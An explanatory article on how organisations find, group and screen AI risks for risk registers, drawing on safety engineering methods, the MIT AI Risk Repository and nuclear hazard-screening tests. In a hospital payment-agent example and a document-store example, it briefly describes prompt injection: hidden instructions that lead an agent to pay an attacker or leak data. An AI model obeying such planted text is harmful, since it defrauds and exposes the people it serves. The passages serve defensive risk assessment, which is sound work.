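# Screening AI risks for risk registers and hazard catalogues

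## What risk registers, hazard catalogues and screening are

A risk register is a maintained list of the risks that an organisation or a state has decided to manage, usually with a score and a named owner for each. A hazard catalogue is a reference list of things that can cause harm, which people who write registers use to find the hazards that concern them. Screening is the step of deciding which proposed risks get a full assessment. All three are routine in civil protection, industrial safety and public administration. They have become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers, companies and officials have proposed many AI risks, from poor-quality outputs to systems acting outside anyone's control, and nobody can study all of them with equal care.

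### Hazard, event, consequence and risk

Official bodies do not all use these words the same way. *Risk Lexicon* (2021) describes how Britain's product-safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety & Standards, had to settle its own definitions by polling an internal panel and then a panel of outside academics. An entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary (IEC (2013)) notes that French speakers use *risque* both for a fire hazard and for the chance and severity of the harm.

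Most of the shared definitions come from two international documents. ISO 31073 is the International Organization for Standardization's risk vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints unchanged. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is written for people who draft safety standards. Both define a hazard as a potential source of harm. An event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and a consequence is what the event leads to.

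In a kettle with a worn flex, the hazard is mains voltage, which is present whether or not anybody is in the kitchen. Someone filling the kettle with their hand near bare wire is in what ISO/IEC call a hazardous situation, meaning that the hazard can now reach them. Touching the wire is the hazardous event, and a burn or a stopped heart is the consequence. The risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are, whether the hazardous event occurs, and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A cut-out switch in the fuse box makes the risk much smaller without changing the hazard.

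An AI example has the same parts. Some general-purpose models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. That ability is a hazard because it is a potential source of harm. A hospital with out-of-date software that outsiders can reach is exposed to it. The event is a break-in by an attacker using the model, and the consequences are cancelled operations and leaked patient records. If the developer restricts who can use the ability, or the hospital updates its software, the risk falls even though the model still has the ability.

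ISO 31073 also has a wider term, risk source, for any element that alone or in combination could give rise to risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats hazards as one class of risk source: those with a property or state that can itself do damage, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Unclear authority over decisions, poor data and a badly specified objective have no such property but can still produce risk, so an assessor who looks only for hazards may miss them.

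ISO 31073 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, so it includes an unexpectedly successful product launch. Guide 51 limits the word to harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) because the aim is to protect people. That seems right for a list of AI dangers, though a company's general register will often follow the broader definition and mix threats to the public with threats to revenue.

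### Four lists that look alike

A risk register belongs to a particular organisation, such as a government or a firm. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and it is meant for people who plan for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary groups. According to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website, a risk must be able to do substantial damage at a national level to be included. A risk that would ruin only one firm belongs on that firm's register instead.

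A hazard catalogue has no such owner. The leading example is the set of Hazard Information Profiles, which the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC), a federation of scientific bodies, first published in full in 2021 and have since revised. Each profile gives a hazard's definition, synonyms, drivers, typical impacts and references, but not its likelihood in a particular country. Users usually get from a catalogue to a list of priorities the way officials in the Maldives did for a national strategy. *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) describes how they matched local names for hazards to the international ones, then used disaster statistics and projections to review which hazards concerned them.

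A taxonomy groups similar risks into classes so that researchers and assessors can use the same names for them. Several exist for AI, including the AI Risk Repository. The UN profiles are also partly a taxonomy, because they sort their entries into eight types and 39 clusters. An incident database holds reports of past events. Analysts and developers use the AI Incident Database, or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor, to see what has gone wrong with systems like theirs. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a taxonomy can give a false sense of completeness and that voluntary incident reports favour whatever drew public attention. A risk's absence from either is therefore weak evidence that it can be ignored.

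### Screening, step by step

Assessors collect candidate risks, describe and group them, apply tests, make a decision, record it and review it later. The UN catalogue is a good example because its editors have published much of their method.

Hazard catalogues began with names collected from existing hazard glossaries. Glossaries of AI risks are still new, so finding those risks takes other methods as well. The next step is to describe each risk, because a name like "AI misuse" is too vague to test. A description such as "Criminals use a general-purpose model to break into hospital networks" specifies an actor, a means and a victim, so two assessors could agree on whether a given event falls under it.

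Grouping then determines how broad each risk is when it is screened. If an assessor splits one risk into ten narrow versions, each may look too small to list, even though the whole would have passed easily. Lumping ten different risks together creates an entry that will pass almost any test, but its eventual owner will learn very little from it about what to do.

The UN editors required every hazard to be able to affect a community, to have measurable components in space and time, and to have measures available both to prevent it and to respond to it. They excluded hazards that compound or cascade, underlying drivers of disaster such as climate change, and complex human activities in which they could not identify a limited set of hazards.

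A break-in at a hospital would meet the second condition because it has a place and a date. A gradual loss of human skill as people hand their work to AI would meet it only if somebody found a way to measure the loss. Slowness alone would not disqualify it, since the catalogue includes sea level rise and desertification. The third condition is the main concern for novel AI risks. It keeps a catalogue practical, but it also excludes hazards for which nobody has yet worked out a defence, even though somebody perhaps ought to be working on them.

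The decision needs people with the authority to make it. In the 2025 revision, eight technical teams proposed changes and a steering group drawn from 18 organisations approved them. The editors then published a table matching every old identifier to its new one, so that users could trace what happened to each entry. A fuller screening record also includes the reasons for each change. Review is the last step and leads back to the first. Work on the revision began in 2023, two years after the first set of profiles, and the editors recommend regular updates.

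Scoring and ranking come after screening. Scoring gives each listed risk a value for likelihood and a value for impact, and ranking puts the results in order. Ireland's state audit office, the Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General, rates likelihood on a five-point scale from "remote" to "already happening". Its *Office Risk Report Q3 2026* (2026) ranks failure to deliver the programme of performance audits first, too small a budget allocation second and cyber or data breaches third. Such a table can rank its entries correctly and still omit the risk that should have come first. Careful scoring won't reveal the omission, because scorers assess only the risks that passed screening.

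Screening and scoring overlap somewhat. An assessor can hardly decide whether to include a risk without some rough idea of how bad it could be, so screening is partly scoring done early with poorer information. ISO 31073 has no separate term for screening. It divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, and the choice of which risks to carry forward falls somewhere between identification and analysis. This may be one reason why organisations so often make that choice without noticing.

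### The four outcomes

A candidate can receive its own entry. The chemists who revised the UN catalogue gave one to ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient, because of the number and scale of the explosions it has caused.

A hazard can also be merged into another entry. Phosphine, a poisonous gas, tends to cause much smaller accidents, so the same team placed it under a general profile for toxic gases. The first edition had four tsunami profiles, one for each kind of trigger, and the revisers combined them because the wave has the same characteristics and effects whatever sets it off. Such a merger loses little if the combined entry still mentions the causes. Similarly, an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital might go under an existing entry on cyberattacks, unless the assessor finds that the AI changes the scale, the speed or the right response enough to justify a separate entry.

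The third possibility is a watch list, which holds candidates that the assessors do not accept now but will reconsider if named evidence appears. An entry such as "Reconsider if a model completes such an attack without expert help" is a decision because it names the evidence to look for, whereas "keep an eye on AI" is too vague to act on.

Finally, the assessors can leave the candidate out, even if they think it harmful. The UN catalogue has no entry for climate change because its editors regard it as a driver that worsens other hazards, such as heatwaves and floods, which have their own entries. A risk may also be on a different list. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), for example, lists 26 chronic risks, which are continuing problems that weaken a country over years.

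The finished list does not show whether assessors considered and rejected a missing item or nobody ever proposed it. For example, PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), the online index of the UN catalogue, has seven cyber hazards, including malware and phishing, but no entry for AI.

### Two ways to be wrong

Screening can list a risk that does not matter, and it can omit one that does.

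Needless entries waste money and attention. According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations worked on the UN's revised list, which ended with 281 hazards. That is more than one person per hazard, and they only had to describe the hazards. Geologists distinguish at least 19 categories of landslide, and the editors judged it impossible to profile each of these and every dangerous chemical separately. An entry in a register takes more work, since it needs an owner, controls and periodic checks for as long as it stays. Attention runs out before money does. A committee that meets for two hours a quarter can give six minutes to each of 20 risks, but only one minute to each of 120, which is probably just enough to read the titles.

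Omitting a risk has no immediate effect, but if the harm occurs later, there will be no owner, budget or rehearsed response for it. An omission can also damage the evidence. UNDRR uses the names in its catalogue to standardise the databases in which countries record disaster losses, so a loss from an unlisted hazard has to go under another heading or none. At the next review, reviewers will then find fewer recorded cases than there were.

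These errors come to light in different ways. Under ISO 31073, even a risk that an organisation knowingly accepts remains subject to monitoring and review, so a reviewer may eventually ask why a listed risk is still on the register. Review does not always reveal the error, because ten quiet years do not show that a once-in-a-century risk was wrongly listed. An omitted risk has no owner and no review date. Nobody has accepted it in the ISO sense either, because acceptance is an informed decision and here there was no information. ISO 31073 also notes that the risk left over after treatment can contain unidentified risk, and ISO/IEC make a similar point about the word "safe", which properly means protected from *recognised* hazards.

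Someone outside the routine therefore has to raise the matter. In March 2026 the board of NHS England, which oversees the English health service, asked how its emergency preparations matched its registers, given that cyber risk was on the strategic register and pandemic risk was not. The answer, according to NHS England's *Risk management*, was that preparedness planning follows the national register, which covers the whole country, while NHS England's own registers cover the organisation. That may be a good answer, but the board had to ask for it. In February 2026 a parliamentarian had asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government keeps all risks in the register under review, and that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*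 (2026). Reviewing the risks in the register does not by itself cover a scenario outside it.

The right balance between the two errors depends on what each costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an entry costs £50,000 a year to maintain, the event would cause £1 billion of harm, and preparation would avert a tenth of it. The entry then pays for itself if the yearly chance of the event is above one in 2,000. But this calculation needs a likelihood, which the later assessment is supposed to produce. An assessor who cannot say whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand cannot use the calculation and has to screen on cruder grounds.

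## How candidate AI risks are found and grouped

Assessors can screen only the risks that someone has thought of. People tend to think of the most recent failure or whatever is in the news, so safety engineers have developed methods in which a team examines a system in a fixed order. Some assessors use these methods, and others start from lists that researchers have already compiled. Both approaches produce overlapping candidates, so assessors then have to decide which ones describe the same risk.

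### Search methods from safety engineering

Ziosi and colleagues describe several methods that are standard in older industries. The least structured is the hazard identification study (HAZID), a brainstorm with a set agenda, held early in a project. People who know the system name its hazards and note what could trigger each one, roughly what would follow, and which controls the designers have or propose. The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) adds prompts. A facilitator turns words such as "timing" and "amount" into questions like "What if the delivery comes a day late?" and "What if it is twice the usual size?"

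A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from how the designers intended the system to work. The team lists the parameters of each part of the system, such as flow and temperature in a cooling pipe, and combines every parameter with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". "No flow" is a deviation from the design, and the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next. The procedure is tedious, since ten parameters and three guidewords give 30 deviations to discuss, but it makes the team consider combinations that nobody would have raised unprompted.

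In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers first divide the system into components, then list the ways each can fail, along with the causes, effects and existing controls. A pump, for instance, can stop, leak or run too fast.

The fishbone method starts with a harm and works back to its causes. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe it for firms that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that do at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The team writes the unwanted event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each broad category of cause, such as machinery, people, environment and management. For each bone, they keep asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Then they check the diagram for gaps and discuss which causes matter most. If the event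 is a failed aircraft tyre, for example, the team might list mismatched tyres under machinery, then trace the mismatch to a mechanic who replaced one old tyre with a newer version. The team will miss every cause in a category they forget to include.

Each starting point has a weakness. A fishbone team finds causes only for harms it has already named. An FMEA team needs no list of harms, but it can spend days on components whose failure would harm nobody. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to use several methods, and they recommend scenario analysis as one that works forwards. A team picks two driving forces, such as the number of companies competing to build AGI and the strictness of regulation, combines them into four possible futures, and looks for risks that each future would create or worsen. They concede that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, but this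 matters less for listing candidate risks than it would for forecasting.

### A HAZOP on a payment agent

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent, a model that can act through other software, read its accounts department's email and pay its suppliers. The agent is meant to pay each genuine invoice once, in full and on time. A HAZOP team might begin with these rows. The last row uses "other than", another common guideword.

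| Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | No | The agent pays nobody | It takes invoices for spam | Suppliers stop deliveries |
| Payments | More | The agent pays an invoice twice | It takes a reminder for a new invoice | The hospital runs short of cash |
| Amount | Less | The agent pays £120 of a £1,200 invoice | It misreads a figure | The supplier charges interest |
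| Information sent | More | The agent emails bank details to a stranger | The stranger asks for them | Criminals defraud a supplier |
| Payee | Other than | The agent pays an attacker | An email contains hidden instructions | The hospital loses the money |

Most of these rows suggest a control. The hospital could match invoices to purchase orders, cap the size of any payment, and phone a supplier before accepting new bank details. These are useful results for an afternoon's work, and the team did not have to change the method.

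The difficulty lies in the phrase "intended function". The hospital specified one function, but an agent with an email account can do many other things, such as agree to a contract, apologise to a patient in words that admit liability, or open an account with an online service. None of these is a deviation in a parameter on the team's list. The team could add a parameter called "actions" and combine it with "more", but it would then have to go back to brainstorming to identify those actions.

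In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can evaluate the risks of a general model without a defined operating envelope, because it has too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes writing an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for a description of the conditions in which a system should behave properly. For the payment agent, this might be a list of approved suppliers, a limit of £2,000 and a ban on agreeing to anything by email. The team can then run its HAZOP, and the hospital has a list of things to block. But the company that made the underlying model can't write an operating envelope for each of its thousands of customers.

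Another problem with FMEA, Khlaaf points out, is that engineers developed it for hardware, whose components fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design fault causes the same failure whenever the right conditions recur. If the agent follows instructions hidden in an email, it will probably follow similar ones again, and anyone who discovers the wording can send it at will. An average time between failures would therefore be of little use to the hospital. No component broke either, since the email reader read the message and the payment tool made the payment. Koessler and Schuett excluded many hardware techniques for similar reasons, though they would reconsider if AI systems became part of critical infrastructure. FMEA still seems useful for the conventional systems around a model, such as the hospital's connection to its bank.

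The fishbone method has trouble with causal loops. Suppose hospitals give agents more authority because neighbouring hospitals cut costs by doing so, and the neighbours then give their own agents still more. Each hospital's decision is a cause of the others', so a team that kept asking "why?" could keep returning to the same decisions. Koessler and Schuett consider the method unsuitable for such competitive dynamics, which many people regard as a major source of AI risk.

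### Generating hazards from what a system can do

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a system's properties rather than a single intended function. Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for tracing the sequences of events that lead to an accident and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. It became prominent in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. How the adaptation generates hazards is the part most relevant to listing candidate risks.

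An assessor goes through four categories, which Wisakanto and colleagues call aspects:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or writing persuasively.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows that could help to cause harm, for instance about software flaws or human psychology.
- Affordances are the inputs, tools, permissions and surroundings that let it act. The payment agent's include its mailbox and its access to the bank.
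- Impact domains are where harm ends up, among individuals, in society or in the natural environment.

The hierarchy has five levels: categories, groups, single aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. The top three are meant to cover everything. The lower two contain only examples, so assessors must add hazards that fit the system they are assessing. Affordances deserve a separate category because the same model could not pay anyone without access to the bank. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many frontier developers' safety frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies and give less attention to the setting in which people use it.

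Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors three ways of working through the categories. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor holds every aspect fixed except one, raises that one to the highest level plausible for the system, and considers what harm becomes possible. For the payment agent, the assessor might keep its permissions the same but imagine it much more persuasive, in which case it could talk a manager into raising its payment limit. Next, the assessor might keep its persuasiveness the same but remove the limit, in which case a single misread figure could empty the account. This method can uncover a dangerous threshold that an assessor would miss by considering only the system as it stands.

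Competence-incompetence analysis separates harm that comes from doing something badly from harm that comes from doing it well. Duplicate payments are an example of the first. The second could occur if the hospital told the agent to improve the hospital's cash position, and the agent wrote such convincing excuses to small suppliers that one of them waited months for its money and closed. A manager checking whether the agent had followed its instructions would find that it had. Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards of this second kind to cause the larger harms, and consider them harder to find because standard tests are designed to detect errors.

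The last method, interaction analysis, takes aspects in pairs. The assessor considers whether two aspects together create a new route to harm, enlarge an existing one or change its character. A list of 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Sets of three can matter too. For example, strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network together make a sophisticated attack possible. Wisakanto and colleagues do not expect anyone to go through all these sets, and suggest collecting known and imagined threats for them.

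After identifying a hazard, an assessor traces a path from the system to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, a system consults a store of documents before it answers. The system accepts documents from outside, so an attacker plants one containing misleading data or hidden instructions. The system processes and stores the document. During a routine query, it retrieves the text, follows the instructions and sends sensitive data to someone who should not have it, and the resulting harm is a breach of confidentiality.

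An assessor can also trace this path backwards, starting from the leak. The data can leave only if the system is able to send it, treats the planted text as an instruction, and has let the document in. A control could be added at each of these points. Starting from the leak keeps the exercise connected to harms that people care about, while working forwards helps the assessor explore what the system might do.

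Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a list of candidates, since a later assessment can add the detail. Assessors can use bottleneck analysis to decide where to look, but they must still imagine what a more persuasive agent would do. The method also produces duplicates because its categories overlap on purpose. A team may well find the hidden instructions once under email access, again under the agent's abilities and a third time under financial harm.

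### What the MIT AI Risk Repository contains

Many assessors will begin with existing lists, since other people have already identified many of the possible risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered such lists into a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The first version had about 770 risk categories from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version has 1,725 categories from 74 documents.

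The reviewers began with 17,288 records, most of them from searches of academic databases. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the reviewers read titles and abstracts until it predicted that few relevant records remained. They read 7,945 this way and left 9,343 unread. They then read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. To qualify, a document had to contain an original classification of AI risks in general. The reviewers rejected papers about how to assess risks, papers about a single category of risk, and classifications for one field of application. Experts later recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified. Nine of the original 43 had also come from experts, so recommendations account for 40 of the 74 documents included. The selection therefore depends a good deal on which experts knew of the project and what they had read.

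The researchers copied the risk categories and subcategories from each document, word for word where they could. The 1,725 entries therefore include repeats of the same risk, although the paper calls them "distinct" at one point. If five documents list leaks of private data, the database has five entries for them. A single document can contribute two entries if it lists a particular kind of leak under the heading "Privacy risks." Some entries hardly describe a risk. One reads "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation would do harm, and another is as broad as damage to political and economic institutions.

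The researchers sorted the entries using two taxonomies, each adapted from an existing one to fit what they had found. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They could classify 1,480 entries this way. The source documents attribute 42% of these risks to AI systems, 38% to humans, and the rest to both or to no one in particular. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. About 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it, and the rest span both phases or have no stated time.

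The domain taxonomy sorts 1,506 entries by subject into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, which is probably the best use of the repository for screening. One person can go through the 24 headings and write a specific candidate risk under each that applies, whereas most committees would be unable to work through 1,725 overlapping entries.

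Each source in the repository is also incomplete. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20. A hospital that copied a typical framework would therefore start without two-thirds of the subdomains. Over three-quarters of the documents discuss AI system safety or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and two documents (3%) mention the welfare of AI systems.

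These percentages measure the share of general frameworks that include a subject, so they do not support a ranking of the risks. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Framework authors also read one another's work, so 50 documents that mention discrimination do not represent 50 independent judgements that it matters.

The rules for choosing documents also affect the percentages. Because the researchers excluded works on a single category of risk, a subject with a large specialist literature can look neglected. For example, a hundred papers solely on interacting AI systems would not change the 7% figure. A newly recognised risk will also have a low percentage, because most of the documents were published before anyone had described it. A low percentage is a good reason to check whether one's own list includes the subject, but it is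 not evidence that the risk is small.

The sorting may also be unreliable. Slattery and colleagues did not have two people independently extract and classify every entry, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would put new risks under the same headings. A difference of a few percentage points between two categories may reflect who did the coding.

### Searching for kinds of risk that are on no list

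A checklist covers only the kinds of risk that someone has put on it. Developers of the most capable models are best placed to look for new kinds of risk, since they see a model before anyone else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what twelve developers had published about how they manage severe risks. Every developer scored between 0 and 10% on processes for identifying new kinds of risk.

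Most of the twelve developers monitor between two and four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, indicate that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to discover how it fails, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA, the chip maker, says it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues found no developer that described a deliberate search for categories of risk it had not already named.

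The scores cover only public commitments, so a company that searches thoroughly for risks in private but publishes nothing would still get 0%. They also depend on the researchers' own criteria. Even so, one company's poor drafting is unlikely to explain twelve scores in such a narrow range.

Ordinary red-teaming does not fill the gap, because testers mostly report the kinds of risk they were told to look for, such as help with cyberattacks. Wisakanto and colleagues add that red-teaming overlooks flaws that testers can't demonstrate on demand, and that failing to elicit an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. An open-ended search needs some testers with no assigned subject. It also needs someone assigned to receive findings that fit no existing heading, because otherwise the testers will drop them or file them under the closest one.

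Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish risks that nobody has thought of from those that people understand but the assessor has overlooked. The second kind is much easier to find. A clerk in a hospital's accounts department may know that suppliers often change their bank details by email, and would see the danger at once if someone described the hospital's new AI agent to her. Other fields can also help assessors find overlooked risks. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest going through MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that computer intruders use, and working out an AI version of each. For phishing, that might be deceptive emails that a model tailors to each recipient. They also allow assessors to ask language models for ideas, provided that people sort the results. A model that learned from the existing literature will probably repeat a lot of it, so this may work better for filling gaps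 than for discovering new risks.

### Five risks grouped in five ways

All this searching leaves an assessor with too many candidates, many of them versions of one another. The way to group them is not obvious. Consider five risks that the hospital might find:

1. Criminals use a general-purpose model to break into the hospital's network.
2. An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the payment agent sends him money.
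3. A fraudster uses an AI copy of the finance director's voice to make a clerk transfer money.
4. The payment agent pays a batch of invoices twice.
5. AI scheduling software double-books the operating theatres after an update.

| Risk | Source | Pathway | Actor | Harm | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break-in | Ability open to misuse | Attack on a computer system | Criminal | Cancelled operations | Isolate the network and restore data |
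| 2. Hidden instructions | Obedience to strangers' text | Attack on a computer system | Criminal | Lost money | Suspend the agent and recall payments |
| 3. Copied voice | Ability open to misuse | Deception of an employee | Criminal | Lost money | Recall the payment and warn staff |
| 4. Duplicate payments | Unreliable output | Unchecked error | Nobody hostile | Lost money | Suspend the agent and recall payments |
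| 5. Double-booking | Unreliable output | Unchecked error | Nobody hostile | Cancelled operations | Restore the old version and schedule by hand |

Each column groups the risks differently. Grouping by source puts the break-in with the copied voice, because both involve someone misusing what a model can do. This suits the developer, who can restrict the model but can't control the hospital's network. Grouping by pathway puts the break-in with the hidden instructions, which suits a security team because both are attacks on a computer system.

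Grouping by actor leaves the hospital with only two groups, crime and accident. Koessler and Schuett similarly divide risks into misuse and accidents, but add a class of structural risks for harms that arise from economic, political and social forces acting together. Separating crime from accident helps the hospital decide whether to call the police, but the division can fail where people and AI systems both contribute. In risk 2, the attacker intended the theft and the agent carried it out. Such a case would probably go under "other" in the MIT repository's causal taxonomy, as about a fifth of the classified risks do.

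Grouping by harm is natural for a board that wants to know what could stop the hospital's operations, but it puts an intrusion together with a faulty update, which have only that result in common. Slattery and colleagues describe their domain taxonomy as a classification by effects, yet it would place the three ways of losing money in three different domains: hidden instructions under privacy and security, the copied voice under malicious actors, and duplicate payments under system failures. The domains mix sources, pathways and harms. This matters little in a catalogue, where a user only has to find things.

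Koessler and Schuett note that people who write taxonomies usually want categories that do not overlap and together cover everything. Slattery and colleagues allow overlap, as do Wisakanto and colleagues. Overlap helps in finding risks, because a risk missed under one heading may be found under another. But it causes problems in a register, where every entry has an owner and a score, because the same risk may be entered twice.

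### When two risks should share an entry

For a register, the best place to start when grouping risks is the response to them, because a register exists to assign specific actions to specific people. A workable rule is that two risks should share an entry if the same owner would use mostly the same controls to prevent them and the same plan to deal with them, and if one severity rating fits both. Otherwise, they should have separate entries with a note linking them.

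Under this rule, the break-in and the double-booking remain separate entries, even though both lead to cancelled operations. The head of IT security would own the first and the manager responsible for theatres the second, and no measure prevents both. Both entries can refer to the same plan for running the hospital on paper. The copied voice goes into the hospital's existing entry on payment fraud, because a clerk who rings the finance director back on a known number will stop the fraud whether the caller is a machine or a human mimic.

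Hidden instructions and duplicate payments are a closer case, and the right grouping can change with the controls. The finance director owns both risks, a payment cap and a second approver would reduce both, and the response to each is much the same. However, a supplier paid twice will probably return the extra money, and a thief won't. Without a payment cap, the theft could be far larger than the mistake, so it should have its own entry. If the cap is £2,000 and someone checks the account daily, the losses are close enough for one entry that names both causes.

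If the hospital ignored the rule and put all five under "AI risk", the entry would hide these differences. It would need one owner, perhaps the chief information officer, who has no authority over clerks or theatre schedules. Its causes would have little in common. The owner could report good progress because of a new approval process for AI software, which would do nothing about criminals who use their own models. One score would have to cover both a late invoice and a hospital that can't operate.

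Splitting a risk into several entries also causes problems, most often double counting. Suppose, with invented figures, that the payment agent has a one-in-ten chance each year of sending £200,000 to a thief. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. If the finance team lists this as fraud, the IT team as agent failure and the purchasing team as a supplier problem, anyone who adds up the register gets £60,000, and the hospital may buy three overlapping remedies. Separate entries can also make one cause look like several. If two incidents are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year, the chance of both happening that year is one in a hundred, but if a single flaw in a shared model causes both, it can be close to one in ten.

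Firms differ in how they list AI among their risks. Gartner, a consultancy that sells advice on risk among other things, surveyed 225 senior risk and assurance leaders in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire*, 54% said their organisations list AI both as its own entry and within other entries. The share that list it only as a separate entry fell from 36% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. The article does not break down the remaining 23%, who may include AI only in other entries or not at all. These figures may not hold for firms in general, but the fall suggests that a single entry for AI is becoming harder to justify as more departments use it.

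Another Gartner survey in the same article shows how splitting a risk into several entries can affect a ranking. Among the 308 risk managers, auditors and executives surveyed, four of the five highest-ranked emerging risks concerned AI: the discovery of software vulnerabilities by AI, misjudged AI strategy, losing ground to competitors that use AI better, and a workforce unprepared for AI. The last three overlap, since a firm with a poor AI strategy is likely to have untrained staff and to fall behind its rivals. Combining them into a single entry would have freed two places in the top five for other risks. Separate entries may still be right if the strategy director, the sales director and the head of personnel would each do something different, but then AI's four places out of five don't measure its share of the total risk.

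Listing AI both as its own entry and within other entries, as most of Gartner's respondents do, can work if the entries cover different things. The separate entry can cover what one owner does for the whole organisation, such as keeping an inventory of agents and deciding what each may access. Particular harms then stay in the entries owned by the people who would have to respond to them, and the hospital scores each harm once.

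## Tests for leaving a hazard out

Once assessors have grouped their candidates, they need stated reasons for dropping some of them. Nuclear engineers have the most explicit ones. A team that assesses a power station has to consider external hazards such as earthquakes, floods and aircraft crashes. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes an industry list of 68. Modelling them all in detail would waste most of the effort, because few matter at any one site. Bohn and Lambright reported in *Procedures for the External Event Core Damage Frequency Analyses for NUREG-1150* (1990) that earthquakes and fires were by far the largest contributors to risk in every assessment up to then.

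### Five grounds for exclusion

Hickman's *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983), a manual for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), contains four general tests, which Bohn and Lambright restate with examples. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists a fifth, about slow hazards, in later guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency and from Canada. A team can drop a hazard for any of these reasons:

- It can do no more damage than the events for which engineers designed the plant. Buildings that can resist certain earthquakes and tornadoes can also withstand a blast of 3 pounds per square inch. If no explosion on a nearby railway could exceed that pressure at the plant, the team can ignore such explosions.
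- It is much rarer than another hazard with similar uncertainties, and could not have worse consequences.
- It cannot happen close enough to affect the plant. Landslides and volcanic eruptions often fall under this test, though the safe distance depends on their size.
- Another hazard already covers it. A storm surge, for instance, counts as external flooding.
- It develops so slowly that people would have time to remove the threat or protect the plant.

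The fourth reason in effect merges hazards. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that recent US licence applicants no longer drop a hazard for this reason alone, and instead use it to place the hazard in a broader class. A standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS) also requires the team to confirm each exclusion by walking round the plant and its surroundings.

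### Numerical tests and bounding analysis

For the hazards that remain, the team can try a bounding analysis, which is a simple calculation with deliberately pessimistic figures. If the result is below a cut-off, the true value should be too, and the team can leave the hazard out. If the result is above the cut-off, the team needs better figures before it can decide.

The usual measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that the reactor's fuel would suffer serious damage:

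core damage frequency = frequency of the hazard × probability of core damage if the hazard occurs

Under the 2013 edition of the ASME/ANS standard, a team can exclude a hazard in any of three ways. The first is to show, using a demonstrably pessimistic analysis, that the core damage frequency is below one in a million per year. The second is to show that the design-basis event, the version of the hazard that engineers designed the plant to withstand, happens less than once in 100,000 years on average and has a less than one in ten chance of causing core damage when it happens. Multiplying those two limits also gives one in a million per year. The third is to meet the criteria in the US regulator's Standard Review Plan. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives the one-in-ten figure in the second test as a yearly rate, but *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Fiely,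 Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a plain probability, which the multiplication requires.

Other rules and guidance that the Nuclear Energy Agency surveyed use different cut-offs:

| Rule or guidance | What the team estimates | Cut-off per year |
|---|---|---|
| ASME/ANS standard, United States | Core damage | 1 in 1 million |
| NUREG/CR-5042, a US technical report | Core damage | 1 in 10 million |
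| N290.17, a Canadian standard | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in 10 million |
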